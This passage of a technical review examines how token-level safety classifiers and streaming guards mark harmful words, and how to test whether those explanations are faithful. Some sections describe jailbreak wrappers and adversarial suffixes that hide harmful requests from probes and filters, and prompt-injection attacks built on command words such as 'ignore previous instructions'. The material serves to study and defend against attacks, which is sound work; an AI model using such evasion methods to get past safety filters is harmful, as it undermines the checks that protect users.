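The table shows how well the marks match GPT-4o mini's labels. The scores are F1 for unsafe words, as percentages, using the large encoder and the same dataset for training and testing:

| Method | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 31.7 | 33.4 | 17.7 |
| SHAP | 45.9 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
| Separate word classifier | 69.5 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
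| LEG | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |

The separate word classifier learned from the same word labels as LEG but had no prompt head, so learning both tasks together seems to improve the marks. The benefit doesn't always carry over to new data. When both were trained on ToxicChat and tested on WildGuardMix, LEG scored 38.1 and the separate classifier scored 47.9.

The comparison with LIME and SHAP is much less informative. The test labels came from the same procedure as the training labels, so LEG was trained to reproduce them. LIME and SHAP had no such training, apart from a threshold that Islam and Surdeanu tuned to turn their scores into marks. The two methods also have a different purpose, which is to find the words that affect a classifier's score. If the classifier reacts to "how to", LIME should highlight it, but this test counts that as an error.

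The setup may have further disadvantaged LIME and SHAP. Islam and Surdeanu applied them to probabilities, which produce small scores when the classifier is confident, and then used one threshold for every prompt. So the gap between 31.7 and 79.6 shows that LEG is better at marking the words GPT-4o mini would choose, but not that its explanations are more faithful.

To check GPT-4o mini's synthetic labels, one human expert marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each test set. Agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 for AEGIS2.0, 0.545 for WildGuardMix and 0.436 for ToxicChat. Most disagreements were about where a phrase began or ended. For example, GPT-4o mini often marked "kill" where the expert marked "kill someone".

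The expert's marks also provide a fairer test of LEG:

| Source of the marks | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, asked directly | 53.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 |
| LEG large | 66.1 | 58.4 | 50.4 |
| LEG large, trained on labels from three smaller models | 52.1 | 40.6 | 26.7 |

LEG scored 13 to 17 points lower against the expert's labels than against the synthetic ones. It still beat GPT-4o mini on two of the three datasets, perhaps because the two opposed questions produce better labels than one direct question. But the expert's labels cover only 150 prompts and reflect one person's judgment, and Islam and Surdeanu don't report how LIME and SHAP scored against them.

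Word marks work less well when the harm doesn't come from particular words. For example, a request for the full text of a novel can be a violation without containing an alarming word. On WildGuardMix's copyright prompts, LEG base scored 87.3 for the prompt label but only 47.7 for the marks.

### The effect on the classifier's accuracy

To find out whether marking words costs accuracy, Islam and Surdeanu trained the same encoders to predict only the prompt label. The table gives F1 for unsafe prompts, averaged over three training runs, with the same dataset for training and testing:

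| Dataset | Base, label only | Base, LEG | Large, label only | Large, LEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.4 | 86.6 | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| WildGuardMix | 87.2 | 86.9 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| ToxicChat | 76.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 78.6 |

On AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix, the differences were all under one point. On ToxicChat, the large model gained 4.1 points and the base model lost 7.9. Scores there varied by one or two points between runs, so chance alone probably doesn't explain either change.

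The base model's problem was mostly false alarms. In the run that Islam and Surdeanu examined, it caught 89.5% of the unsafe ToxicChat prompts, but only 54.1% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. Choosing a better threshold on separate data raised its F1 from 67.4 to 75.0, which suggests that the model could still rank prompts fairly well but had the wrong cutoff. The label-only model didn't get the same adjustment, so it isn't clear whether the base model would still do worse if both were adjusted.

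The unusual loss function probably explains only a small part of the fall, because the base model scored only 70.7 even with the plain version. The smaller encoder may lack the capacity to learn both tasks, but Islam and Surdeanu didn't test this.

Word labels helped more when the training and test datasets differed. In those tests, the large LEG model beat its label-only counterpart in all six combinations, and the base model did so in five. The large model gained most when trained on AEGIS2.0 and tested on ToxicChat, where F1 rose from 61.2 to 70.0.

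Word labels also reduced the large model's false alarms on XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain words like "kill". Its false positive rate fell from 33.6% to 22.0% with AEGIS2.0 as training data, and from 6.4% to 1.6% with WildGuardMix. The choice of training data mattered more than the word labels. Word labels clearly reduced the base model's false alarms only when it was trained on ToxicChat.

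LEG's accuracy is close to that of much larger guards. On WildGuardMix, WildGuard scored 88.9 with 7 billion parameters, and LEG large scored 87.7 with 304 million. On an H100, a high-end GPU, LEG large takes 14.6 milliseconds to classify a prompt and mark the evidence. Islam and Surdeanu ran LIME with 1,500 altered copies of each prompt. At LEG large's speed, running those copies one at a time would take about 22 seconds per prompt.

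### Masking the marked words

A classifier could learn to mark the right words for one head while its other head relies on something else. The two heads share an encoder, but the training loss doesn't require the prompt head to use the marked words. To test whether it does, Islam and Surdeanu masked the words that LEG marked as unsafe with the most confidence and ran it again. The table shows the large model's F1 for prompt labels, with the same dataset for training and testing:

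| Words masked | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 88.0 | 79.8 |
| Top 1 | 66.1 | 83.9 | 70.9 |
| Top 2 | 50.3 | 80.2 | 63.2 |
| Top 3 | 37.8 | 77.7 | 56.8 |

Masking three words cost 50 points on AEGIS2.0 but only 10 on WildGuardMix. One possible reason is that WildGuardMix contains long adversarial prompts that repeat the evidence, so plenty remains after three words are gone. Results for models trained on one dataset and tested on another offer a partial check. The next table shows how many points of F1 the large model lost when three words were masked:

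| Training data | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 50 | 17 |
| WildGuardMix | 35 | 10 |
| ToxicChat | 53 | 30 |

Every model lost less on WildGuardMix, so something about its prompts seems to matter. But the model trained on WildGuardMix also lost the least on both test sets, which suggests it learned to use more of the text. Islam and Surdeanu don't report prompt lengths or separate results for adversarial prompts, so the role of length remains a guess. Adversarial prompts alone can't explain the difference, because AEGIS2.0 has them too.

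They also didn't mask random words as a control. Masking any three words of a short request could remove most of its content, so it's unclear how much of the 50-point fall is due to LEG's choice of words. As with ConceptX, a fair control would mask the same number of random content words. Masking tests have other flaws, such as producing text unlike anything in the training data.

LEG's design allows another check. The prompt head is linear, so the log-odds of "unsafe" can be divided exactly among the tokens:

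log-odds = b + Σ αᵢ (w · hᵢ)

Here w is the difference between the prompt head's weights for "unsafe" and "safe", and b is a constant. Each term in the sum is one token's contribution. If the tokens with the largest contributions are mostly unmarked, the marks are a poor guide to what the prompt head used. As with Yin and colleagues' detector, each token's vector also contains information from other tokens, so this check can't show which words influenced the encoder's output.

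### Marking harm during generation

A streaming guard must score every token of a response. To train one, Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts with responses. A language model first labeled each sentence as harmful or harmless. Nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences count as harmful, and all other words count as harmless. Li and colleagues also tried asking a strong language model to identify the harmful words directly, but found the results unreliable.

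If "Heat the mixture in a clean glass jar" is a harmful sentence, this rule labels "clean" and "jar" as harmful along with "heat" and "mixture". So the word labels are sentence labels with the function words removed, and a mark on "jar" doesn't mean the jar matters.

Their guard, the Streaming Content Monitor, has one scorer for tokens and another for the whole response. Training includes a penalty when the two disagree:

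penalty = −ln(1 − r + r·t)

Here r is the probability that the response is harmful and t is the highest probability for any token. If r is 0.9 and t is 0.2, the penalty is 1.27, and it falls to 0.05 if t rises to 0.95. The penalty pushes the monitor to mark at least one token in a harmful response. The ordinary token labels have to discourage marks in harmless responses, because the penalty is zero whenever r is zero.

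After training, Li and colleagues discard the whole-response scorer. The monitor stops the chat model once it has marked k tokens, with k between 1 and 10. A higher k produces fewer false alarms but misses more harmful responses. The table compares this approach with the same language models trained to judge complete responses. The scores are the average of F1 for harmful and harmless responses:

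| Model size | Complete response | Same classifier, partial responses | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

Ordinary classifiers scored 7 to 14 points lower on unfinished text, but training on token labels recovered nearly all of this loss for the two smaller models. The 7-billion-parameter monitor beat the version that read complete responses, but that version did worse than much smaller models, so it may have trained badly. On average, the monitor detected harm after reading only the first 18% of a response.

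A streaming guard can flag a response early because it is judging the prompt instead of the response. *HaloGuard 2.0* describes a guard that learned to do this. In its first set of training data, 97.8% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well without reading further. When the developers tested it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. Its marks would also have been misleading, because they appeared on the first words of the response when the cue was in the prompt.

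The developers then trained the guard on another 106,043 responses and averaged the weights of the old and new models. About half of the unsafe responses in the new data became harmful partway through. The average F1 on six English test sets rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%. These are the company's own results, but other developers could easily copy the test with paired responses. That test would be useful for the Streaming Content Monitor, which also reads the prompt and was trained on harmful responses that almost all came from harmful prompts.

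The streaming model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gets its labels differently. According to *HaloGuard 2.0*, Qwen's developers cut each unsafe response off at every point and had a model continue it several times. They looked for the earliest point from which most continuations were unsafe, then had a language model confirm that point. A token can therefore be labeled unsafe before anything harmful has appeared, because the label depends on how the response is likely to continue.

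The same word, "unsafe", means something different in each of these systems:

| Classifier | What an unsafe token means |
|---|---|
| LEG | GPT-4o mini would probably list this word as evidence |
| Streaming Content Monitor | This is a content word in a harmful sentence |
| Qwen3Guard's streaming version | The response will probably be unsafe if it continues from here |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | The harmful part of the response has begun |

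Only the first comes close to explaining which words led to the label. The last two are more useful for deciding when to stop the chat model than for showing a reviewer what was wrong.

Streaming may still reduce accuracy somewhat. On a test of responses in 17 languages, the best version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete responses scored 78.1, while the best streaming version scored 75.8 despite having twice as many parameters.

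### Comparing guardrails of different granularity

In their survey of guardrails, Wang and colleagues asked whether token-level guards block more harmless prompts than guards that judge whole texts or conversations. A version of SelfDefend that uses a language model to find the harmful part of a prompt had the highest false positive rate, 22.1%, on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look toxic. WildGuard flagged over 10% of these prompts when it read only the prompt and under 5% when it also read the response.

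Wang and colleagues conclude that finer-grained guards tend to be less useful because they miss context. But the guards they compare differ in much more than granularity. SmoothLLM, their other example of a token-level guard, randomly changes characters in the prompt and looks for keywords in the chat model's replies, so it doesn't mark evidence in the prompt. They also count WildGuard as a "session-level" guard when it reads both prompt and response. Its lower false positive rate may come from having the response as extra information, since a harmless response is good evidence that the prompt was harmless.

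The two versions of SelfDefend allow a closer comparison. One looks for the harmful part, while the other first summarises what the user is trying to do. The second raised fewer false alarms on OR-Bench and let fewer attacks through (36.1% compared with 42.5%). This fits the idea that looking for a harmful part can hurt accuracy, though the two sets of instructions may differ in other ways.

### Probes that read only the last token

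With a probe, one can keep the classifier the same and change only which tokens it reads. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, studied probes that read a chat model's activations at the last token of the prompt. He trained them on plain harmful and harmless prompts, without any jailbreaks. He then tested them on harmful requests, on the same requests inside jailbreak wrappers, and on XSTest:

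| Prompts flagged (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| The same requests in wrappers | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |

The wrapper made the probes miss requests they would otherwise have caught. Making the probes larger didn't reliably help. For OLMo3, the share of wrapped requests caught fell to 55.7% when Doda increased the width of the probe's inner layer from 64 to 1,024.

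He then ran the same probes at every token of the missed prompts. In all 279 prompts where he could locate the original request, the probe scored at least one token of the request above the threshold. For Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, while the score at the prompt's last token averaged 0.174. It looks as though the probe detected the request and the wrapper then lowered the score at the last token.

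But the probes also gave high scores to harmless text. If the highest score at any token decides the label, the probes flag every jailbreak but also every XSTest prompt. With Llama, the highest score in an XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, the same as for the hidden requests. A heat map of these scores could therefore highlight a question about killing a Python process as strongly as a harmful request. The probes were trained only on the last token, so their scores at other tokens may not mean much. Comparing the scores in each request with those in equally long pieces of its wrapper would help show whether high scores locate the harm, but Doda doesn't report this.

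Using the whole sequence of activations worked much better. Doda trained two simple statistical models, called hidden Markov models, one on the activations from harmful prompts and the other on those from harmless prompts. For a new prompt with T tokens, the score is

s = (1/T) · [ln p_harm(z₁, …, z_T) − ln p_benign(z₁, …, z_T)]

where z₁ to z_T are compressed versions of the activations. A high score means that the sequence looks more like those from harmful prompts. This caught 97 to 98% of the wrapped requests and flagged 6 to 15% of the XSTest prompts, so it improved on the last-token probes in both respects. Reading every token can therefore improve accuracy, provided that one high score isn't enough to decide the label.

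This score, s, can also be divided into signed contributions from each token, because the log-probability of a sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. Doda doesn't use the score this way, and he presents the method as a diagnostic tool rather than a finished detector. But these contributions would explain the score that decides the label, unlike the highest single-token score from a last-token probe.

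## Testing whether the explanation is faithful

Most tests of faithfulness remove a highlighted phrase and check whether the classifier's score changes, as it should if the phrase did much to produce the label. But removing words also shortens the text and breaks its grammar, which may affect the score too. A fall in the score therefore means little unless it is compared with the fall from removing other words instead.

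### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues proposed the two standard measures in 2020. Let x be the full text, R the highlighted part, and f the probability of the label that the classifier gave to the full text. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the classifier lost evidence when R disappeared. Low sufficiency is good, because it means that R alone produces nearly the same score. The procedure for one prompt is as follows:

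1. Run the classifier on the full text and record the label and its probability.
2. Rank the units by their attribution scores and decide how many words to remove.
3. Delete the top-ranked units, run the classifier again and compute comprehensiveness.
4. Delete everything except those units, run it a third time and compute sufficiency.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with randomly chosen units of the same size.

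*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) specifies that the label has to stay fixed throughout the test. If the classifier calls the full prompt unsafe and the shortened one safe, the test still uses the probability of "unsafe".

Suppose a user writes, "Thanks for your help yesterday. Tell me how to pick my neighbour's lock. I need to know by Friday." A classifier gives this prompt a 0.90 probability of being unsafe. The probability is 0.20 without the second sentence and 0.94 with only the second sentence. The sentence's comprehensiveness is therefore 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, and its sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.94 = −0.04. The sufficiency is negative because the thanks and the deadline made the prompt look slightly safer to the classifier. In log-odds, the comprehensiveness is 3.58 and the sufficiency is −0.55.

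Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree, so both are worth reporting. With OR evidence, the top unit can have poor comprehensiveness but good sufficiency, and with AND evidence the reverse can happen.

These tests also favour methods that resemble them. A unit's leave-one-out score is the same as its comprehensiveness, so no other method can beat leave-one-out at choosing one unit to delete. A fair comparison has to remove several units at once or fill the gaps differently from leave-one-out.

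### Deletion curves

Results can depend on the size chosen. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) follows DeYoung and colleagues in averaging over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. A deletion curve covers every size. It removes units from the full text one at a time, from the highest-ranked down, and plots the score after each step. If the ranking is good, the curve falls early and the area under it is small. An insertion curve starts with an empty text and adds the units in the same order, so a large area is better.

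The horizontal axis should show the share of words removed. If it shows the number of units removed, a sentence counts the same as a single word, and an explanation made of sentences gets a steeper curve just because each step removes more text.

Another option is to record how much text must be removed before the label changes. *Enjoy the Salience* (2021) measures this as a fraction of the tokens, checking the label after each 5% of the text is removed. The result is easy to explain to a reviewer and works for units of any size, though it depends on the classifier's decision threshold as well as on the evidence.

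Long prompts need smaller deletion steps at the start. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) notes that removing 2% of a 300-token text (six tokens) may already remove everything relevant to the task. If a 600-word story contains a ten-word request, a first step of 5% removes 30 words. That is enough to delete the whole request and 20 words of the story, so the step can't distinguish a precise explanation from a rough one. Removing five words at a time would be more informative.

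### Comparing a sentence with three words

Suppose one explanation of a prompt highlights a sentence of 15 words and another highlights three separate words. These invented results show how far the score falls after each deletion:

| | Top sentence (15 words) | Top three words |
|---|---|---|
| Fall after deleting the highlighted text | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Fall after deleting random text of the same size | 0.40 | 0.05 |
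| Excess over chance | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Deleting the sentence caused the larger fall, but deleting any 15-word stretch would have caused two thirds of it. Deleting the three words caused a smaller fall, almost none of which was due to chance. The fall beyond chance was 0.30 for the three words and 0.20 for the sentence.

The random text should match the highlighted text in shape as well as length. A highlighted 15-word sentence should be compared with a random continuous stretch of 15 words, and three separate highlighted words with three random words from different places. Scattered deletions damage more sentences than one continuous cut, so using the wrong shape could make either explanation look better than it is. If an explanation highlights mostly nouns and verbs, it should also be compared with random nouns and verbs, a control that LEG's masking test didn't include.

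Subtracting chance still leaves one explanation with five times as much text as the other. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) deal with this by removing the same number of tokens for each explanation. They count the distinct tokens in the top-ranked spans, then select the same number of top-ranked single tokens.

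In the invented case, this means comparing the sentence with the top 15 words. Suppose deleting those words lowers the score by 0.70 and deleting 15 random scattered words lowers it by 0.55. The excess is 0.15, less than the sentence's 0.20. So the three words are the better short explanation, but at 15 words the sentence is better. Plotting the excess over chance at several sizes shows where one explanation becomes better than the other, which a single number can't show.

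A single random deletion is a poor control because it may happen to hit the harmful request. With 100 random deletions, one can report the average drop in score and how many deletions lowered the score at least as much as deleting the words the explanation selected. Short prompts are still a problem, because a 40-word prompt contains only 26 stretches of 15 words. Most of these overlap any 15-word sentence in the prompt, so the random deletions remove much of the same evidence.

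Another check, which doesn't need a random control, is whether the score of a merged unit equals the sum of its parts' scores. *Improving Explainability of Sentence-level Metrics via Edit-level Attribution for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) scores individual corrections to a sentence, merges some of them into one unit, and treats the scores as consistent if they pass this check. For safety classifiers, the check can fail even when every score is right, because merging units can change their Shapley values. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look for an interaction before blaming the method.

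### Text that no user would write

Deleting "to pick" from the lock example leaves "Tell me how my neighbour's lock". Few people write like this, and the classifier probably saw little of it in training. If the score falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or just the broken English. Sufficiency tests are affected even more, since they might keep only three words of a 600-word prompt. The error could go the other way with a jailbreak detector that has learned to treat gibberish as a sign of attack, because random deletions might raise a harmless prompt's score.

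Infilling replaces the deleted words with others that fit the context. ReAGent, an attribution method from 2024, uses the encoder RoBERTa to suggest the replacements. Infilling keeps the sentence readable, but a replacement may restore the deleted evidence. A language model asked to complete "Tell me how to ___ my neighbour's lock" could easily choose "pick" again, or "break". Averaging over ten different replacements reduces the risk but takes ten times as many runs. It therefore makes sense to start with plain deletion and use infilling to check surprising results.

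Developers can also train the classifier on incomplete text. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, trained a filter partly on harmless prompts with tokens missing, so that it would learn to classify these fragments as harmless too. This method is only available to someone who can retrain the classifier, and the explanation then applies to the retrained version.

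Normalised scores put prompts on a common scale by dividing the fall by the fall from emptying the text completely:

normalised comprehensiveness = [f(x) − f(x without R)] / [f(x) − f(empty text)]

If the empty text scores 0.05 in the lock example, the result is 0.70/0.85 = 0.82. This makes it easier to compare prompts with different starting scores. Long highlights still have an advantage, because *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* found that normalised scores rise with the amount of highlighted text. The empty text is also an odd input, and the result can become huge if its score is close to the full prompt's.

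### Controlling how much text remains

Soft versions of these tests delete tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their attribution scores, instead of always deleting the top-ranked tokens. The score sᵢ of each token i must lie between 0 and 1. The soft sufficiency test keeps token i with probability sᵢ, and the soft comprehensiveness test removes it with that probability. Both tests remove a token by setting its embedding to zero. Averaging over many random versions tests all the scores, not only the order of the first few.

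Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that this rewards methods whose scores are high on average. In the sufficiency test on film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a result of 0.132, while three gradient methods kept 18 to 21 words and got 0.087 to 0.089. The test ranked random scores above real explanations because it was mostly measuring how much text was left.

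Their remedy is to raise every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same share of the text, π:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π

Suppose three words have scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, which keeps 1.1 words on average. Setting α = 0.5 changes the scores to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keeps 1.6 words on average without changing the words' ranking. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random versions at each value, and report the area under the resulting curve. For comprehensiveness, π is the average share of words removed.

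Huang and Chan tested eight attribution methods on two language models, using three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets. Random scores no longer do best, but they remain close behind in the comprehensiveness test. The best method, Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, averaged 0.919 on one model and 0.520 on the other, against 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores. Nearly three quarters of the larger gap comes from one dataset, BoolQ, where results went as high as 2.4. A normalised result above 1 means erasing part of the text changed the output more than erasing all of it, so it's hard to interpret as a share of the evidence.

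For the most part, the real methods beat random scores only when π was above 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. Controlled retention makes the comparison between methods fairer, but they acknowledge that text with zeroed embeddings may still differ from anything a model would normally receive.

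The idea needs a small change to work for phrases. All the words in a phrase should be kept or removed together, and the average that defines π should weight each phrase's score by its number of words. Otherwise the method with longer phrases could again keep more text.

### Delaunay's comparison of words and tokens

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) applies these measures to "decision models", which work much like safety classifiers. A decision model reads a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer in one run. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so its results need confirmation.

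Delaunay tested leave-one-out, LIME and two versions of KernelSHAP, one on probabilities and one on log-odds. The model was Tev1-0.8B, the smallest of five. The 100 texts came from e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and from artificial emergency-room notes, where it judges how urgently a patient needs care. None were jailbreaks. The table gives average comprehensiveness for the multiple-choice questions, with the top 1 to 50% of units deleted:

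| Method | e-SNLI, words | e-SNLI, tokens | Triage, words | Triage, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.590 | 0.433 | 0.443 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.668 | 0.464 | 0.459 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.453 | 0.469 |
| KernelSHAP, log-odds | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.446 | 0.456 |
| Random order | 0.195 | 0.226 | 0.056 | 0.101 |

According to Delaunay, word and token results differ by at most 0.03. This is true of the four methods' comprehensiveness, which differs by at most 0.02, even on the yes-or-no questions. But sufficiency differs by up to 0.037, and by up to 0.057 for the random control.

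Deleting random tokens did more damage than deleting random words, so the effect beyond that of random deletion is larger for words than for tokens in all 16 combinations of method, dataset and question type. The advantage is small, from 0.01 to 0.05, and the 16 comparisons share only four random controls, so it may be luck. Such close results are unsurprising, because many common words are a single token. The comparison can't show whether phrases or sentences would do as well.

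Leave-one-out had lower comprehensiveness than LIME and KernelSHAP in most of these tests. Delaunay writes that those methods also had consistently better sufficiency, but the e-SNLI results don't support this. On the multiple-choice questions, leave-one-out's sufficiency was 0.277, slightly better than LIME's 0.289. Some of the differences between methods may be sampling noise. In a check on ten texts, rankings based on 512 altered copies correlated at only 0.78 to 0.86 with the same method's rankings based on 1,024.

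The choice of replacement mattered more than the choice between words and tokens. When Delaunay replaced words with the placeholder "[MASK]" instead of deleting them, the comprehensiveness of log-odds KernelSHAP on e-SNLI fell from 0.664 to 0.598, while that of random removal rose from 0.195 to 0.297. KernelSHAP's margin over random removal therefore fell from 0.469 to 0.301. The model seems to react to the placeholder itself, which would make every word appear to matter a little.

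The triage notes also show that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. Delaunay built each note with known sentences that determine its correct urgency, such as one reporting very low blood pressure. On multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, 55% of leave-one-out's top words came from those sentences, compared with 48% for KernelSHAP and 33% for a random order. Leave-one-out therefore agreed best with the intended evidence, but deleting KernelSHAP's top words lowered the model's score more.

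### Planting a rule and looking for it

In ordinary text nobody knows for certain which words a model used. Delaunay got around this by adding a rule to the question, telling the model to label a routine medical note as needing immediate care if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". When the model obeys, the code words must be the evidence. The smallest model obeyed only a third of the time, but the four larger ones obeyed in 88 to 97% of tests. The table covers tests in which the model obeyed, and shows the share of top-ranked words that were code words:

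| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Either of two words | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Any of three words | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Both of two words | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.981 |

Leave-one-out and LIME missed code words when any one of them was enough, as expected with OR evidence. KernelSHAP found them all, with or without log-odds.

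Using log-odds instead of probabilities did affect how often the rule connecting the words could be identified. Delaunay computed interactions between pairs of top-ranked words and checked whether they revealed the right words and the right kind of rule. This worked for 82% of two-word OR rules and 57% of three-word ones with probabilities, compared with 100% and 89% with log-odds, because probabilities near 1 leave little room to measure interactions. For AND rules, probabilities did slightly better (100% against 92%), because log-odds exaggerate tiny changes near zero.

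These percentages come from 28 tests of each kind of OR rule, so log-odds recovered five more two-word rules and nine more three-word rules. The random control looks unreliable here too, because it found none of the code words for the two-word OR rules but 40.5% for the three-word ones. This suggests that it used very few random orders.

Developers could use the same method on any guard that accepts a written policy. They would add a rule about a harmless code word, confirm that the guard follows it, and check whether the explanation attributes the decision to that word. The trigger can also be a phrase or a whole sentence, so longer units are easy to test too.

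The audit also found two ways to explain the wrong number. First, asking the smallest model a multiple-choice question and a yes-or-no question together changed 11.7% of its yes-or-no answers, so the exact request that produced a label has to be repeated when explaining it. Second, the models return a "confidence" value, which in four of the five models measures how unevenly the probability is spread over the answers. For example, probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043 give a confidence of 0.632, but log-odds should be calculated from the 0.896.

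### Finding the words of an attack

Delaunay also tested the models as prompt-injection detectors, using 125 attacks and 125 harmless prompts, 50 of which contained words like "password" or "ignore". The attacks came from Tensor Trust, a dataset from an online game in which players try to break one another's prompt defences. The largest model, Clef-27B, caught 95.2% of the attacks with no false alarms, and the smallest caught 9.6%.

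Delaunay checked whether the top-ranked words in attacks caught by Clef-Flash-9B, a mid-sized model, were typical command words, such as "ignore", "previous" and "instructions". They were command words in 32.8% of cases for leave-one-out, 22.8% for log-odds KernelSHAP and 8.7% for ordinary KernelSHAP. Delaunay did not compare these rates with a random ranking. If a 30-word attack contains three command words, a random ranking would pick a command word 10% of the time, so ordinary KernelSHAP may have done no better than chance.

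A list of command words reflects what a reader would expect the detector to use, so this mainly tests plausibility. The deletion test gives some evidence about faithfulness. Removing the top words lowered the log-odds by 0.59 on average for log-odds KernelSHAP and 0.25 for the ordinary version. The falls were over 2 on the triage notes, though with a different model. The evidence in these attacks may be spread over many words, in which case a phrase like "ignore previous instructions" would be a better unit, but Delaunay tested only single words here.

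In some wrapped jailbreaks, the harmful request can be located exactly. Doda searched for the original request's tokens in the jailbreaks that the probes had missed and found them in 35 to 55%, depending on the model. The search fails when the wrapper rewords or encodes the request, so the prompts with known locations are probably the simpler ones. These prompts can be used to test whether an explanation finds the request, though a jailbreak detector may rightly rely on the wrapper.

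### Erase-and-check

Optimized nonsense suffixes can make a chat model comply with a harmful request, and they can also hide the request from a safety filter. Kumar and colleagues designed erase-and-check to prevent such hiding. It deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. The filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and if it flags any of them, the prompt counts as harmful.

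This guarantees that if the filter flags a request P on its own, it will still flag P after an attacker adds any suffix of at most d tokens. The reason is that one of the shortened versions is exactly P. The guarantee doesn't cover requests that the filter misses on their own.

The number of filter runs depends on where the attacker's tokens might be. For a 40-token prompt and a limit of 20, the numbers are:

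| Where the added tokens may be | What the method deletes | Filter runs |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | The last 1 to 20 tokens | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | Every continuous block of up to 20 tokens | 611 |
| Scattered | Every combination of up to 20 tokens | About 619 billion |

With Llama 2 as the filter and a limit of 20, the suffix version is guaranteed to catch 92% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, and it labeled 97% of harmless prompts correctly. With DistilBERT, a small encoder that Kumar and colleagues had trained on prompts including some from AdvBench, the figures were 100% and 98%. A faster version, RandEC, caught over 90% of attacks while checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts.

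Erase-and-check produces something similar to an attribution, although it isn't an attribution method. If the filter labels the full prompt safe but flags it once the last 18 tokens are removed, that is direct evidence that this span affects the label, obtained without scoring each token first.

### Using attributions to delete a suffix

Djema, Fouchal and Flauzac (2025), in *Explain-Delete-Defend*, tried to replace the repeated deletions with a single one, guided by attribution scores. When the DistilBERT filter labels a prompt safe, their Method A deletes the tokens that contributed most to that label and runs the filter again. If the attribution is faithful, this removes the suffix, and the filter then classifies only the request.

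The attacks were AdvBench requests with added suffixes of up to 20 tokens. With SHAP, Method A caught at most about 75% of them, after deleting 55% of the tokens. With feature ablation, which resembles leave-one-out, it peaked at around 30%. Both results are well below RandEC's. When Method A deleted a quarter of the tokens or less, it caught under 40% of the attacks whose suffixes had eight or more tokens.

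Method A may have to delete so much because the prompts are short. A 20-token suffix makes up half of a 40-token prompt, so even with a perfect explanation, the method would have to delete half the tokens to remove it. Djema and colleagues don't report results for deleting random tokens or for harmless prompts, so it's unclear how much the explanations contributed and how many false alarms the method would cause.

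The claimed saving is also doubtful. Djema and colleagues count two runs of the filter, one before the deletion and one after, but computing the SHAP scores takes many more. Following a single random order of 40 tokens takes about 40 runs, already more than the 21 that erase-and-check needs for a suffix. Attributions could save time against attacks with scattered tokens, but the experiments covered only suffixes.

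Method B drops the filter and explains Vicuna-7B, the chat model that answers the request. To choose an attribution method, Djema and colleagues took 100 AdvBench requests, added a 20-token suffix to each and ranked the tokens. They report that the top 5% of tokens in SHAP's ranking contained all 20 suffix tokens on average. For that to be possible, a prompt would need at least 400 tokens, and AdvBench requests are usually one sentence long. If the request has 20 tokens, the most that each part of the ranking could contain is:

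| Part of the ranking | Tokens | Largest possible share of the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 2 | 10% |
| Top 20% | 8 | 40% |
| Top 50% | 20 | 100% |

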